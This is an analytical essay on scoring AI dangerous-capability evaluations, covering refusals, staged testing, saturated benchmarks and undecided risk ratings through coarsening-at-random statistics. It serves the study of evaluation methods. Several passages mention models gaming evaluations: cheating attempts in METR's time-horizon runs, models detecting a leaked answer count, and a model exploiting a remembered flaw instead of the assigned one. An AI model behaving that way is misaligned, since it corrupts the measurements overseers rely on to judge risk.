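Scoring refusals as failures assumes that the model would have got every refused question wrong. Scoring skipped questions as wrong is a familiar convention in school testing. Robitzsch (2021), in *On the Treatment of Missing Item Responses in Educational Large-Scale Assessment Data*, studied it with simulations and with the 2018 mathematics results from PISA, an international survey of pupils' skills. When simulated pupils skipped only questions they would have got wrong, methods that did not score skips as wrong gave biased results. Scoring skips as wrong gave biased results when skipping reflected a pupil's general tendency to respond. For most countries in the PISA data, scoring skips as wrong fitted better than treating them as a result of that tendency.

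Robitzsch also argues that fit should not decide which scoring rule to use, because a country could exploit a lenient rule by getting its pupils to skip hard questions. When a model is tested for dangerous capabilities, its developer may instead prefer a low score, and if refusals count as failures, the developer can get one by training the model to refuse more. The model would then look less capable without having lost any knowledge.

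Counting refusals as successes closes that loophole. It gives the upper worst-case bound, which OpenAI describes as a "conservative upper bound on performance". But the bound rises as a model becomes more cautious. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of the High tests, and OpenAI attributes the very large jumps in some reported scores mostly to safety training rather than greater capability.

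In the tacit-knowledge results, GPT-5.4 scored 65% when refusals counted as failures and 83.8% when they counted as successes, while Astra scored 63.3% and 90%. The ranking depends on how refusals are counted, and because the ranges overlap, either model could be the stronger one. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI explained that GPT-5.4 looked weak in a chart because its score there, unlike the newer models' scores, did not account for refusals.

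The upper bound also depends on finding all the refusals. OpenAI identifies them with probes, which are typically small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. Some refusals are hard to spot because models learn to give "safe completions", replies that help with part of a request and withhold the rest. If the probes miss a refusal and the marker scores it as wrong, the upper bound is too low.

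SecureBio uses the third treatment in the same system card, leaving out refusals and reporting the share of answered questions the model got right. Statisticians call this a complete-case estimate. Astra scored 57.8% on SecureBio's virology test by this method. That is a little below the 60.2% implied by OpenAI's results on the 322 questions, but SecureBio tested a pre-release version.

A complete-case score estimates the model's score on the whole test only if the model would do as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, which means the refusals are coarsened at random (CAR). Manski calls the corresponding assumption "missing at random" and considers it rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. As with CAR in general, the test results alone cannot refute it.

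Caution can also inflate the complete-case score, c/(1 − r), where c is the share of all questions answered correctly and r is the share refused. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used different prompts to make models more or less willing to answer factual questions. For each of five models, the more cautious prompt lowered c but raised c/(1 − r). The models were refusing for lack of knowledge, and a model that skips the questions it is least likely to get right should score better on the rest. Safety refusals need not follow the same pattern.

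The range is widest when a model refuses most of the test. SecureBio found that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% on its test of knowledge about human pathogens and refused almost no questions. GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 did better on the questions they answered, but GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the test and Opus 4 refused over 90%. If GPT-5.4 got 65% of its answered questions right (a figure chosen for illustration), its score on the whole test could be anywhere from 42% to 77%. The range for Opus 4 is more than 90 points wide. SecureBio sensibly marks such results on its charts, fading any point with more than 25% refusals and adding a warning sign above 90%.

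Leaving refusals out can also discard evidence of capability. In a series of protein-design tasks, the GPT-5.5 version sometimes said it could not help and then supplied part or all of a solution. On one task it made a refusal statement in every run and still earned credit. SecureBio's complete-case method excludes every run with a refusal statement, so that task had no refusal-corrected score, even though the raw score showed that the model could do some of the work.

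Evaluators face a similar choice when a model cheats. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of software task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours when they counted as successes, and 71 hours when they were discarded. Discarding them removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and that estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of the three figures robust and used other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge the model.

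### Does refusal depend on what the model knows?

Refusals clearly depend on the subject. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which models screened 200 biological sequences, 100 standing in for toxins and 100 for harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 71 of the toxin items and 18 of the harmless ones, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37. The answered items are therefore a distorted sample for estimating the models' error rates. But these counts do not show whether the models would have got the refused items right or wrong.

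A model may refuse questions it could answer, because detailed knowledge may make it better at recognising that a question is dangerous. It may also refuse questions it would often get wrong, if the dangerous questions are the more obscure ones. Some apparent safety refusals could even occur because the model doesn't know the answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that refusals due to missing knowledge and refusals for safety share an internal commitment to refuse and differ in how the model then specifies it, so an evaluator may struggle to separate them.

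The most direct evidence comes from two small open models. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave them questions on hazardous subjects in open-ended and multiple-choice form. In multiple choice, the models correctly answered the questions they had refused in open-ended form about as often as the questions they had never refused. That supports leaving refusals out of the score, which for Astra would suggest a tacit-knowledge score near 86%. But the result may not carry over to Astra, a much larger model with different safety training. Astra refused about a quarter of the tacit-knowledge test even though that test is multiple choice.

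The effect of ability on whether people answer a question can also vary within one test. *A multidimensional latent class IRT model for non-ignorable missing responses* (2014), a study of human exam-takers, found that ability strongly affected whether they answered a set of mostly mathematical questions, but had only a weak effect for questions on logic and verbal comprehension. A single rule for handling unanswered questions would therefore have been wrong for part of the exam.

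If subject matter explains the refusals, an analyst can assume coarsening at random within each subject. Take an invented breakdown of the 60 tacit-knowledge questions that matches Astra's totals:

| Subject | Questions | Right | Wrong | Refused | Share right among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine laboratory work | 40 | 33 | 3 | 4 | 91.7% |
| More hazardous work | 20 | 5 | 3 | 12 | 62.5% |

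Applying each group's success rate to all its questions gives 36.7 + 12.5 = 49.2 right answers, or 82%. The complete-case score of 86.4% is too high here because most of the answered questions are easy. The adjusted figure is still uncertain because it uses eight answers to represent 20 hazardous questions. OpenAI says the real test covers five stages of creating a biological threat, so a table of refusals by stage would let readers make this correction.

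An analyst can also narrow the interval with a weaker assumption. Robitzsch describes a scoring rule that gives a skipped multiple-choice question the credit expected from a random guess. Each tacit-knowledge question has four options, so guessing on the refused questions would add 4 right answers on average and bring Astra to 42 out of 60, or 70%. If we assume that Astra would do no worse than chance on those questions, its expected score is between 70% and 90%. This assumption is easier to defend than the assumption that refused and answered questions are alike, but the interval still contains the threshold. Manski's Law of Decreasing Credibility describes this trade-off, in which stronger assumptions give sharper but less credible conclusions.

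### Versions trained not to refuse

A better solution is to get the missing answers from a helpful-only version of the model, also called "railfree", which has no external filters and has not learned to refuse. SecureBio asks developers for such versions to assess what a model could do if someone got around its safeguards.

Sometimes the only way to get a score is to test a helpful-only version of the model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* includes a task on evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders. The version intended for release refused the task outright, so its worst-case interval covered the entire scale and there were no answered cases to average. The helpful-only version got the highest score SecureBio had recorded on the task, so scoring the refusals as failures would have put one of the strongest results at zero.

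Still, the helpful-only version is a different model. Its extra or altered training may change what it knows or how well it reasons, as well as its willingness to answer. OpenAI gave both versions of Astra three of the tests for the Critical tier in biology:

| Test | Ordinary Astra | Helpful-only version | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of changes to a human protein | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
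| Cell entry by bat coronaviruses | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mutations in evolving viruses and plasmids (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only version did better on two tests and worse on the protein test. If the only difference were that it no longer refused, it should not have done worse, so the lower score could be noise or a small loss of ability. This does not affect the rating, because both versions are far from all three thresholds, and OpenAI used the higher score for the protein test. But a gap of a few points could matter on a test where the score is close to the threshold.

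Evaluators comparing models can reduce this problem by treating them all the same way. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers gave o4-mini the same anti-refusal training as their open model gpt-oss before comparing the two on biology. The training's side effects may partly cancel out in such a comparison, though the training could still affect one model more than the other.

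In its account of the tacit-knowledge test, OpenAI gives no helpful-only score. SecureBio had a helpful-only version of Astra, but the scores it published on the knowledge tests came from the ordinary pre-release version. A useful check would be to give the helpful-only version all 60 tacit-knowledge questions and report its results separately for the 44 that ordinary Astra answered and the 16 it refused. If the two versions did about equally well on the 44, an analyst would have some reason to use the helpful-only answers for the other 16. If 10 or more of those were correct, Astra would pass the threshold on the combined count. Doubt would remain about the 16, because the two versions learned to treat such questions differently and nobody can compare their answers there.

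## Testing in stages, and tests that reach their ceiling

Evaluators also leave gaps in the record on purpose, because they do not have the resources to give every model every test. OpenAI runs automated tests first. If a model's scores stay below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may recommend no further action instead of ordering a deep dive, such as a laboratory study. The record may therefore lack deep-dive results for models that scored low on the automated tests.

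The doctor in Jaeger's medical example likewise gives a second test only after a positive first. Those data are coarsened at random (CAR) because the first result is recorded, and staged AI testing is also CAR if the first result is recorded. But an analyst cannot tell from CAR alone how many of the unstudied models are dangerous.

### A screen and a full study of 100 models

Suppose an evaluator screens 100 models for a dangerous capability, and a full study always correctly shows whether a model is above the threshold. All the numbers are invented.

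| Screen result | Models | Truly above | Truly below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Cleared | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Total | 100 | 36 | 64 |

The evaluator studies all 40 flagged models and none of the others. An analyst who counts the unstudied models as below the threshold estimates that 30% of models are above it, while one who uses only the studied models estimates 75%. The true share is 36%. Rating every flagged model as above the threshold until its study is finished, a precaution like Astra's High rating in biology, would give 40%.

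If the evaluator publishes the studies but not the screen results, CAR fails, because a missing study is possible on either side of the threshold but much more common below it. Of the 64 models below the threshold, 54 go unstudied (84%), compared with 6 of the 36 above it (17%).

Publishing the screen results restores CAR, but the analyst still can't work out the share. Let s be the proportion of models that the screen flags, a the proportion of flagged models that are above the threshold, and b the same proportion for cleared models. The face-value likelihood is

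s⁴⁰(1 − s)⁶⁰ × a³⁰(1 − a)¹⁰.

It doesn't contain b. The best estimates are s = 0.4 and a = 0.75, so the overall share is 0.30 + 0.60b, which could be anything from 30% to 90%. The share is not identified, even though the mechanism is ignorable. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior on b, independent of the other two parameters, will expect a share of about 60%. Half of that figure comes from the prior on b, which screening more models in the same way would never change.

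The evaluator can correct this by studying some of the cleared models. If she picks 10 of the 60 at random, she will find 1 above the threshold on average. Scaling that up gives 6 of the 60, and adding the 30 flagged ones recovers 36%. With only 10 extra studies, the estimate is rough. She will find none about 32% of the time, which gives an estimate of 30%; one about 42% of the time, which gives 36%; and two about 21% of the time, which gives 42%.

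Now suppose she picks the 10 cleared models that seem most suspicious to her, for reasons she doesn't publish, and 4 turn out to be above the threshold. An analyst who takes those 10 as typical will infer that 24 of the 60 are above, bringing the total to 54%. She has found more dangerous models than a random check would have, which may be what she wanted, but the estimate is now much worse. The analyst can safely say only that 34 models are above the threshold and 50 remain unstudied, so the share is between 34% and 84%.

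Publishing the hunch would only partly help. If the evaluator lists the 10 as suspicious and the other 50 as unsuspicious, the data are CAR again, but she has studied none of the 50. She would also need to study a few of those, chosen at random. For the same reason, outsiders need to know why OpenAI's advisory group ordered a deep dive, as well as the results.

### Which procedures produce CAR data

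The hunch caused trouble because the evaluator used information about the models that her published record left out. Gill and colleagues proposed that a coarsening procedure should use no more information about the true value than the final report reveals, which rules this out. Jaeger considers this requirement most appropriate when an experiment aims to find the true value and may fall short, which describes capability testing well.

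Gill and colleagues also proposed randomised monotone coarsening, a procedure designed to meet this requirement. The evaluator starts with every score possible. She picks a set of scores, checks whether the model's score is in it, and discards the scores that the answer rules out. Then she either stops and reports the remaining scores, or picks a smaller set and checks again. She may base these choices on chance and earlier answers, but not on any other information about the score.

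This always produces CAR data. Any two scores in the final set would have produced the same results at every step, and so led to the same choices with the same probabilities. Suppose an evaluator first checks whether a score is at least 40, then studies a random sixth of the models below 40. The report "below 40, not studied" has a probability of 5/6 whether the score is 5 or 35.

Gill and colleagues could not think of a more general mechanism that would arise in practice, but wondered whether this was "just a lack of imagination". *Learning and Reasoning With Incomplete Data* (Jaeger, 2010) presents this remark as a challenge.

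In the second kind of procedure, multiple grouped data, someone picks a partition of the scale without regard to the score, as the archivist did by tossing a coin. Jaeger shows that this produces exactly the same range of data as randomised monotone coarsening, because an evaluator can make all her random choices in advance. In the example of 100 models, she could draw lots before the screen to decide which models she will study even if the screen clears them. For those models, the possible reports are "flagged, above", "flagged, below", "cleared, above" and "cleared, below". For the others, the last two merge into "cleared, not studied". The lots therefore determine the partition, independently of the score.

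The third procedure, propose-and-test, can generate every CAR mechanism. The evaluator draws a statement at random from a fixed list, checks whether it is true of the model, and publishes it if so. Otherwise she draws again. If Q(U) is the probability of drawing the statement "the score is in U", then

P(Y = U | X = x) = Q(U) / Σ Q(V), with V running over the statements that are true of x.

The data are CAR if the sum is the same for every x. Suppose the list is "at most High", "at least High" and "not High", each drawn with probability 1/3. Two of the three are true of any model, so the sum is always 2/3 and each true statement is published with probability 1/2. CAR fails if the evaluator instead draws the first two with probability 0.4 each and the third with probability 0.2, because she will then publish "at least High" for half of the High models and two-thirds of the Critical ones.

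Propose-and-test also violates Gill and colleagues' requirement. An evaluator who draws "at least High", finds it false and then publishes "at most High" knows that the model is below High but doesn't report it. Readers can still take her report at face value, but only if the probabilities balance exactly.

A confidentiality scheme could have this weakness too. A developer could take the true tier, add one drawn at random from all the tiers, and publish the resulting set. If there are three tiers, each equally likely to be drawn, a High model and a Critical model each have a 1/3 chance of being reported as "High or Critical", so the data are CAR. They are no longer CAR if the developer is more likely to add milder tiers.

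Jaeger turned these ideas into two formal conditions. Both assume that the evaluator makes every random draw in advance, independently of the score. A procedure is honest if, once the draws are fixed, every score that a report allows would have led to that same report. It is robust if the data stay CAR when the probabilities of the draws change, as long as the set of possible draws stays the same. Jaeger proved that honest and robust procedures produce the same kind of data, namely data coarsened completely at random. The random check on cleared models is robust, since the evaluator could study a third of them instead of a sixth without losing CAR. Propose-and-test is not robust, since its data stopped being CAR when the probabilities were no longer equal.

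Gill and Grünwald object that this definition of robustness is too strict, because a fair coin or die is an ordinary object that nobody has to fine-tune. They describe a procedure that generates every CAR mechanism using only uniform random choices. It takes a list of overlapping sets in which every score lies in exactly k sets, and picks one of the k sets containing the score at random. But the k needed for some mechanisms grows exponentially with the number of possible scores, so it is hard to believe that those mechanisms occur naturally.

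The dispute matters little for AI ratings, since a developer seems very unlikely to choose at random between several true statements about its model. The practical concern is whether the evaluator publishes every result she used to decide what to do next.

### ExploitBench and the problem of full marks

A test can also stop being informative because models get too good at it. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests models on 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. In May, GPT-5.5 was the only one of the eight public models tested to reach the last of the 16 steps, running arbitrary code. It did so on one flaw, using its developer's own command-line tool. Anthropic's unreleased Claude Mythos Preview reached that step on 18 flaws. Less than four months later, OpenAI reported a score of 100% for Astra, even at the lowest reasoning effort it tried.

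A stronger model than Astra could not score higher. If m is the lowest latent score at which a model always gets full marks, a perfect result shows only that θ is at least m. Statisticians call this right-censoring. The usual example is a medical study that ends while some patients are still alive, so the researchers know only that those patients survived at least that long. With a fixed ceiling, every model at or above m gets full marks with probability 1, so the data are CAR and the analyst can use the factor P(θ ≥ m) in the likelihood. It would be a mistake to record 100% as an exact score and conclude that two models with full marks are equally capable.

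In practice, a model can reach the ceiling without being reliable. OpenAI gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends in arbitrary code execution. If each attempt on every flaw independently has a 60% chance of success, the model has a 99% chance of full credit on any one flaw and about a 66% chance of a perfect score on all 41. At 80% per attempt, the chance of a perfect score is about 99%.

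Average success rates across attempts can reveal differences that don't show up when a task counts as solved after one success. On Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks, Astra solved 9 of 10 tasks at least once but succeeded in only 59% of its attempts on average. The number of output tokens used can also reveal differences. On SRE-Bench, which tests the analysis of software without its source code, Astra solved 99.2% of the problems within four tries, using about a quarter as many output tokens as GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 68.7%.

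Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may also overstate its ability because of contamination. In the task where Astra exploited a flaw it remembered instead of the one it was given, it got credit for a skill it had not shown. If such recall was common, "at least m" may be false of Astra's ability to exploit unfamiliar flaws. That would be misclassification, which CAR does not cover. The ceiling may hide some of Astra's ability, and we cannot tell from the score alone whether that effect is larger than the effect of contamination.

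OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. On this version, Astra ran arbitrary code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. This result is better evidence of its ability than the 100% score.

### Ceilings below 100%, and cut-offs above the ceiling

A test can reach its ceiling before any model gets full marks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models cannot be told apart statistically and their scores are close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. When only the first condition holds, it calls this stagnation. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks that found high or very high saturation in 29 of them.

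Faulty grading can lower a test's ceiling. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find flaws in JavaScript engines. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grader could not always identify which part of the code had caused a failure. This capped models' scores until OpenAI added a second agent to check the causes.

Tests also lose information gradually. As models improve, the easy questions stop distinguishing between them first, so a score near the top depends on a shrinking number of hard ones. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) concludes that a high score can become less meaningful even when it is calculated correctly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) identifies transcripts of models' work as a promising source of further evidence. It also discusses item response theory, which estimates ability while allowing for the difficulty of each question. But if a model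 answers everything correctly, the usual maximum-likelihood estimate of its ability is infinite, so the method can't measure ability above the test's ceiling without outside assumptions.

Whether saturation matters for a rating depends on where the test's ceiling lies relative to the cut-off. OpenAI used two tests, an internal set of hacking puzzles and CVE-Bench, to assess whether models were High in cybersecurity, and retired both because they were saturated. Full marks on them could still support a rating of at least High. But if their ceiling lies below c₂, the cut-off for Critical, a model just above the cut-off for High and a model well into Critical would both get full marks.

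To distinguish those two models, evaluators need tests hard enough that neither reaches the maximum score. On Sandbox Bench, a set of 22 attacks on software similar to OpenAI's internal systems, Astra succeeded on 10 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 1. OpenAI's experts also had Astra work on a real browser and operating-system kernel, where no fixed list of questions capped its results.

Very hard tests have the opposite problem, a floor. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of Irregular's seven hardest challenges, so the results don't distinguish between the two models. They also don't show that either model is completely unable to solve them, since a model with a one-in-three chance on each challenge would still fail all seven about 6% of the time.

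### Lower bounds from limited testing

OpenAI treats its test results as lower bounds even when scores are far from the ceiling, and a model's actual capability can be much higher than its score. Kang, Gwon and Park (2026), in *Stopping Is Not the Limit*, ran two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro, on ExploitBench with a budget of 2,000 turns. Without intervention, DeepSeek stopped early in 97% of runs and MiMo in 93%. When the researchers kept the models working, the average number of credited steps rose from 3.1 to 4.9 for DeepSeek and from 3.0 to 5.4 for MiMo.

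On a subset of 21 flaws, MiMo scored 32.4% when it decided when to stop and 67.0% in the best of the longer set-ups. GPT-5.5 had scored 58.6% on the same flaws, so the longer set-up moved MiMo from far behind to ahead. But GPT-5.5 had only 300 turns and its score is also a lower bound, so these figures don't show which model is more capable.

The lower bound in such a result depends on how capable the model is, so it is usually wrong to enter the result in the likelihood as "at least this much", as one would for a score at the ceiling. Suppose a capability has four equally likely levels. Testing reveals a model's full level 70% of the time and falls one level short 30% of the time, except that a level 1 model is always found to be at level 1. The evaluator reports "at least level 2".

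| True level | Chance of the report "at least 2" | Probability at face value | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 1/3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

A reader who takes the report at face value expects a level of 3, and one who ignores the words "at least" expects 2. The correct expectation is 2.3. With a fixed ceiling, all the strong models get the same result, but here a level 4 model would have produced a higher lower bound. The report is therefore evidence against level 4, though it doesn't rule it out. To use lower bounds properly, an analyst needs an estimate of how far testing tends to fall short, which studies like that of Kang and colleagues can provide.

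### When stopping or retiring a test is informative

Most long tests have a limit, and whether it is set in turns, time or money can affect the results. Lee and Brumley capped ExploitBench at 300 turns, each with one round of thinking and one tool use. They rejected a time limit because it would penalise models whose providers happened to be slow that day. Under a two-hour limit on ExploitGym, the number of turns models completed varied about eightfold. Lee and Brumley also rejected a cost limit because prices per token vary by a factor of ten. A run that reaches a turn limit is cut off regardless of how it was going.

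The situation is different if the model decides when to stop. In the runs that Kang and colleagues extended, the models sometimes declared a step impossible. DeepSeek went on to achieve the step in 10.6% of those cases, compared with 21.8% in runs on the same tasks without such a declaration. For MiMo the figures were 13.7% and 28.7%. Part of the difference arises because runs without a declaration had their whole length in which to succeed. Still, the declarations probably gave some indication of whether the model would succeed, though they were sometimes wrong. Scoring abandoned runs as failures will therefore underestimate the model, and assuming they would have gone as well as the rest will probably overestimate it.

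Evaluators may also stop as soon as a model succeeds. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of breaking into a target on each attempt, and it succeeds on the fifth. If p is the chance of success per attempt, the likelihood is p(1 − p)⁴, the same as if the evaluator had planned five attempts and only the last had succeeded. The stopping rule is ignorable because it depends only on recorded results. But averaging the success rates from many such targets would give about 40%, double the true figure, because a success on the first attempt counts as 100%. Dividing all the successes by all the attempts avoids this bias. With 100 targets, there would be about 500 attempts and 100 successes, or 20%.

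The same reasoning applies to retiring a whole test. If a developer drops a test because earlier models had published scores near the top, the reason is already public, and the missing result gives no further evidence about the new model. If the developer runs the test on the new model and then drops it because of the result, the gap is evidence about that model. For a saturated test, the hidden score would probably be high, so anyone who filled the gap with an average would underestimate the model.

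Publishing a final score removes the problem for the current model. OpenAI did this for two biology tests that it was retiring from its assessment of the Critical tier. Astra scored 0.0% against a threshold of 30% on predicting which proteins bind, and 11.27% against 90% on designing DNA sequences. OpenAI retired the protein test because a label in the computer environment revealed how many correct answers there were, and some earlier versions of the model had detected it. It retired the DNA test because the test marked designs against another model's predictions instead of laboratory results. These are good reasons to give the two low scores little weight, and readers can do so because OpenAI published both the scores and the reasons.

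## Ratings that say a danger level cannot be ruled out

Evaluators sometimes run out of useful tests before they can tell whether a model is above or below a threshold, but they still have to publish a rating. They may write that they cannot rule a tier out, or that they will treat the model as if it had reached the tier. Both are undecided reports. For a single threshold, the true value is either "below" or "above", and an undecided report is the set {below, above}. An analyst who takes that set at face value learns nothing from it, because it includes every possible value. But evaluators probably don't issue undecided reports equally often for weak and strong models, and an analyst who ignores this can reach badly mistaken conclusions.

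### Undecided ratings at OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2025, OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry. In its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was taking a precautionary approach, as it had with the earlier ChatGPT agent. Thirteen months later, OpenAI rated Astra, a much stronger model, High in biology on the same precautionary basis.

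When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it called this situation in biology a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not strongly support the claim that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

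Anthropic's CB-1 ratings, which concern help with known chemical and biological weapons, fall in this zone. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes the threshold, and treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. In September it did the same for Mythos 5.1, noting that this model was generally more capable than earlier ones it had "conservatively treated" this way. But in the summary of the September card, Anthropic wrote that it judged the model to have CB-1 capabilities. A reader of the summary would record {above}, although the detailed section supports only {below, above}.

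At the CB-2 threshold, which concerns new weapons, Anthropic resolved its doubts in the other direction and concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross it, though it called this a much less clear judgement than for previous models. In one exercise, teams of biologists used Mythos 5 to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams of general microbiologists outperformed all three teams that included specialists. Anthropic thought the model might now be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas, but found it weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. Another evaluator could have written "cannot rule out" on the same evidence, so an analyst should probably record {below}, with some chance of misclassification.

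A test can also give an inconclusive result when scores have reached its ceiling. On a test of how well models run influence campaigns, a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its upper tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

OpenAI's cybersecurity rating of Astra is different because the company later resolved the uncertainty. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical tier. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from a few days of test results and expert assessments. On September 1, after further tests and the expert-led attacks on a browser and an operating system, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model met the threshold. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, High,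 and Astra was the first it rated Critical. OpenAI has therefore published all three possible reports for this threshold: {below}, {below, above} and {above}.

### Why these ratings cannot be coarsened at random

Suppose an evaluator sometimes concludes that a model is below a threshold and is sometimes undecided, but never concludes that a model has reached it. If some models have reached the threshold, her reports cannot be coarsened at random (CAR).

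The proof takes two lines. Under CAR, each report U has a single probability q(U), which is the same for every true value that U allows. Each model gets exactly one report, so for any true value, the probabilities of the reports that allow it must add up to 1:

below: q(ruled out) + q(undecided) = 1

above: q(undecided) = 1

Together these give q(ruled out) = 0. But the evaluator does rule some models out, so CAR fails. She has to be undecided about every model above the threshold, because no other report would be true. CAR would then require her to be undecided about every model below it too.

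This is a special case of a result by Jaeger, who built on a lemma of Grünwald and Halpern. CAR fails if the reports that one true value could lead to include all those that another could lead to, plus at least one more. Under CAR, the shared reports would have the same probabilities for both values. Those probabilities would already add up to 1 for the value with fewer reports, leaving none for the other value's extra report, which has a positive probability. Here "above" can lead only to "undecided", while "below" can lead to "ruled out" or "undecided". Jaeger uses the same test to show, without calculating any probabilities, that CAR fails in the standard Monty Hall game, where the host can open either of two doors if the prize is behind the contestant's door and only one otherwise.

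Replacing "undecided" with a finer scale, such as one that runs from "unlikely but possible" to "probably reached, treated as High", does not help if every phrase on the scale still allows that the model is below the threshold. A model below the threshold could then receive any rating that a model above it could, and the only additional rating it could receive is "ruled out".

The contradiction is avoided only if the evaluator never rules anything out or if no model is above the threshold. In the second case, "below" is the only possible value, so there is no equation for "above". An analyst who assumes CAR for a mixture of "ruled out" and "undecided" ratings is therefore assuming, probably without noticing, that no model has reached the danger level.

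The proof assumes that the evaluator never rules out a model that is above the threshold. If she sometimes does, "ruled out" no longer means {below}, and an analyst could reinterpret it as {below, above}, too. The lists would then be identical and CAR would be possible, but only if she ruled out dangerous models as often as safe ones, which would make her ratings useless.

### An example with 100 models

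In this invented example, 30 of 100 models are above the High threshold. The evaluator clears 60% of the models below it, is undecided about the rest, and never declares that a model has reached High.

| Report | Truly below | Truly above | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| Undecided | 28 | 30 | 58 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A journalist who counts every precautionary rating as High will report that 58% of models have reached that level, nearly double the true share of 30%.

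A statistician who uses the face-value likelihood gets a worse answer. If p is the share above the threshold, each of the 42 cleared models contributes a factor of 1 − p. Each undecided model contributes a factor of 1, because every model is certain to be either below or above. The likelihood is

(1 − p)⁴² × 1⁵⁸,

which is largest at p = 0. She concludes that no model has reached High. More data would not help, since 42,000 cleared models and 58,000 undecided ones would give the same estimate. Dropping the undecided models also gives 0%, because none of the 42 remaining models is above the threshold. Counting each undecided model as half a High model gives 29%, which is nearly right, but only because the undecided models in this example happen to split almost evenly.

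Someone interested in a single undecided model faces a related problem. Suppose he knows that 30% of models are above the threshold. At face value, "below or above" tells him nothing, so he stays at 30%. But 30 of the 58 undecided models are above, so the correct probability is 0.30/0.58, or about 52%. Bayes' rule in the form of odds shows where the difference comes from:

P(above | undecided) / P(below | undecided) = [P(above) / P(below)] × [P(undecided | above) / P(undecided | below)].

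The odds start at 30 to 70. The evaluator is undecided about all the models above the threshold and 40% of those below, so the last factor is 1/0.4, or 2.5. That raises the odds to 75 to 70.

The factor depends on how good the evaluator is at clearing safe models. If she cleared 63 of the 70 safe models instead of 42, she would be undecided about only 37 models, and 30 of those (81%) would be above the threshold. "We cannot rule it out" is therefore more worrying from an evaluator who can usually clear safe models than from one who has barely tested the model.

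Readers who see only the totals of 42 and 58 can't tell what fraction of safe models the evaluator clears. Any true share of dangerous models from 0% to 58% fits those totals, so estimating it requires assuming a clearance rate for safe models and, ideally, checking how much the estimate changes with that rate.

### When evaluators also declare a threshold reached

CAR becomes possible once the evaluator sometimes declares that a model is above the threshold, as OpenAI did with Astra. The two equations are then

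below: q(ruled out) + q(undecided) = 1

above: q(declared) + q(undecided) = 1.

Neither list of reports now contains the other. Jaeger, following Grünwald and Halpern, includes this pattern among those in which three reports can be CAR. But the equations still require the evaluator to be undecided at exactly the same rate for models above and below the threshold, so she must also recognise dangerous models at the same rate as she clears safe ones.

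A few positive findings don't make it safe to ignore undecided ratings. Suppose that in the example above she declares 18 of the 30 dangerous models to be above the threshold. She is then undecided about 12 of the 30 and 28 of the 70, which is 40% of each group. The face-value likelihood is p¹⁸(1 − p)⁴², which peaks at 18/60, the correct 30%. Of the 40 undecided models, 12 are above the threshold, which is also 30%. But if she declares only 6 of the dangerous models to be above it, the face-value estimate falls to 6/48, or 12.5%, while 24 of the 52 undecided models, or 46%, are above the threshold.

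An even-handed evaluator finds models near the cut-off hard to judge and those far from it easy, whichever side they are on. This produces equal indecision about the two groups only if they have similar proportions of hard cases. In another invented example, the evaluator is undecided about 70% of the models near the cut-off and 10% of the others.

| True position | Models | Undecided | Ruled out | Declared |
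|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far below | 50 | 5 | 45 | 0 |
| Just below | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Just above | 20 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| Far above | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

She is undecided about 15 of the 30 models above the threshold (50%) and 19 of the 70 below it (27%). CAR fails even though she treats both sides alike, because most of the models above the threshold are only just above it. The face-value estimate is 15/66, or 23%, while the true share is 30%. This pattern seems likely when frontier models have only recently begun to reach a danger level. If many models later move far beyond the threshold, the imbalance could shrink or reverse.

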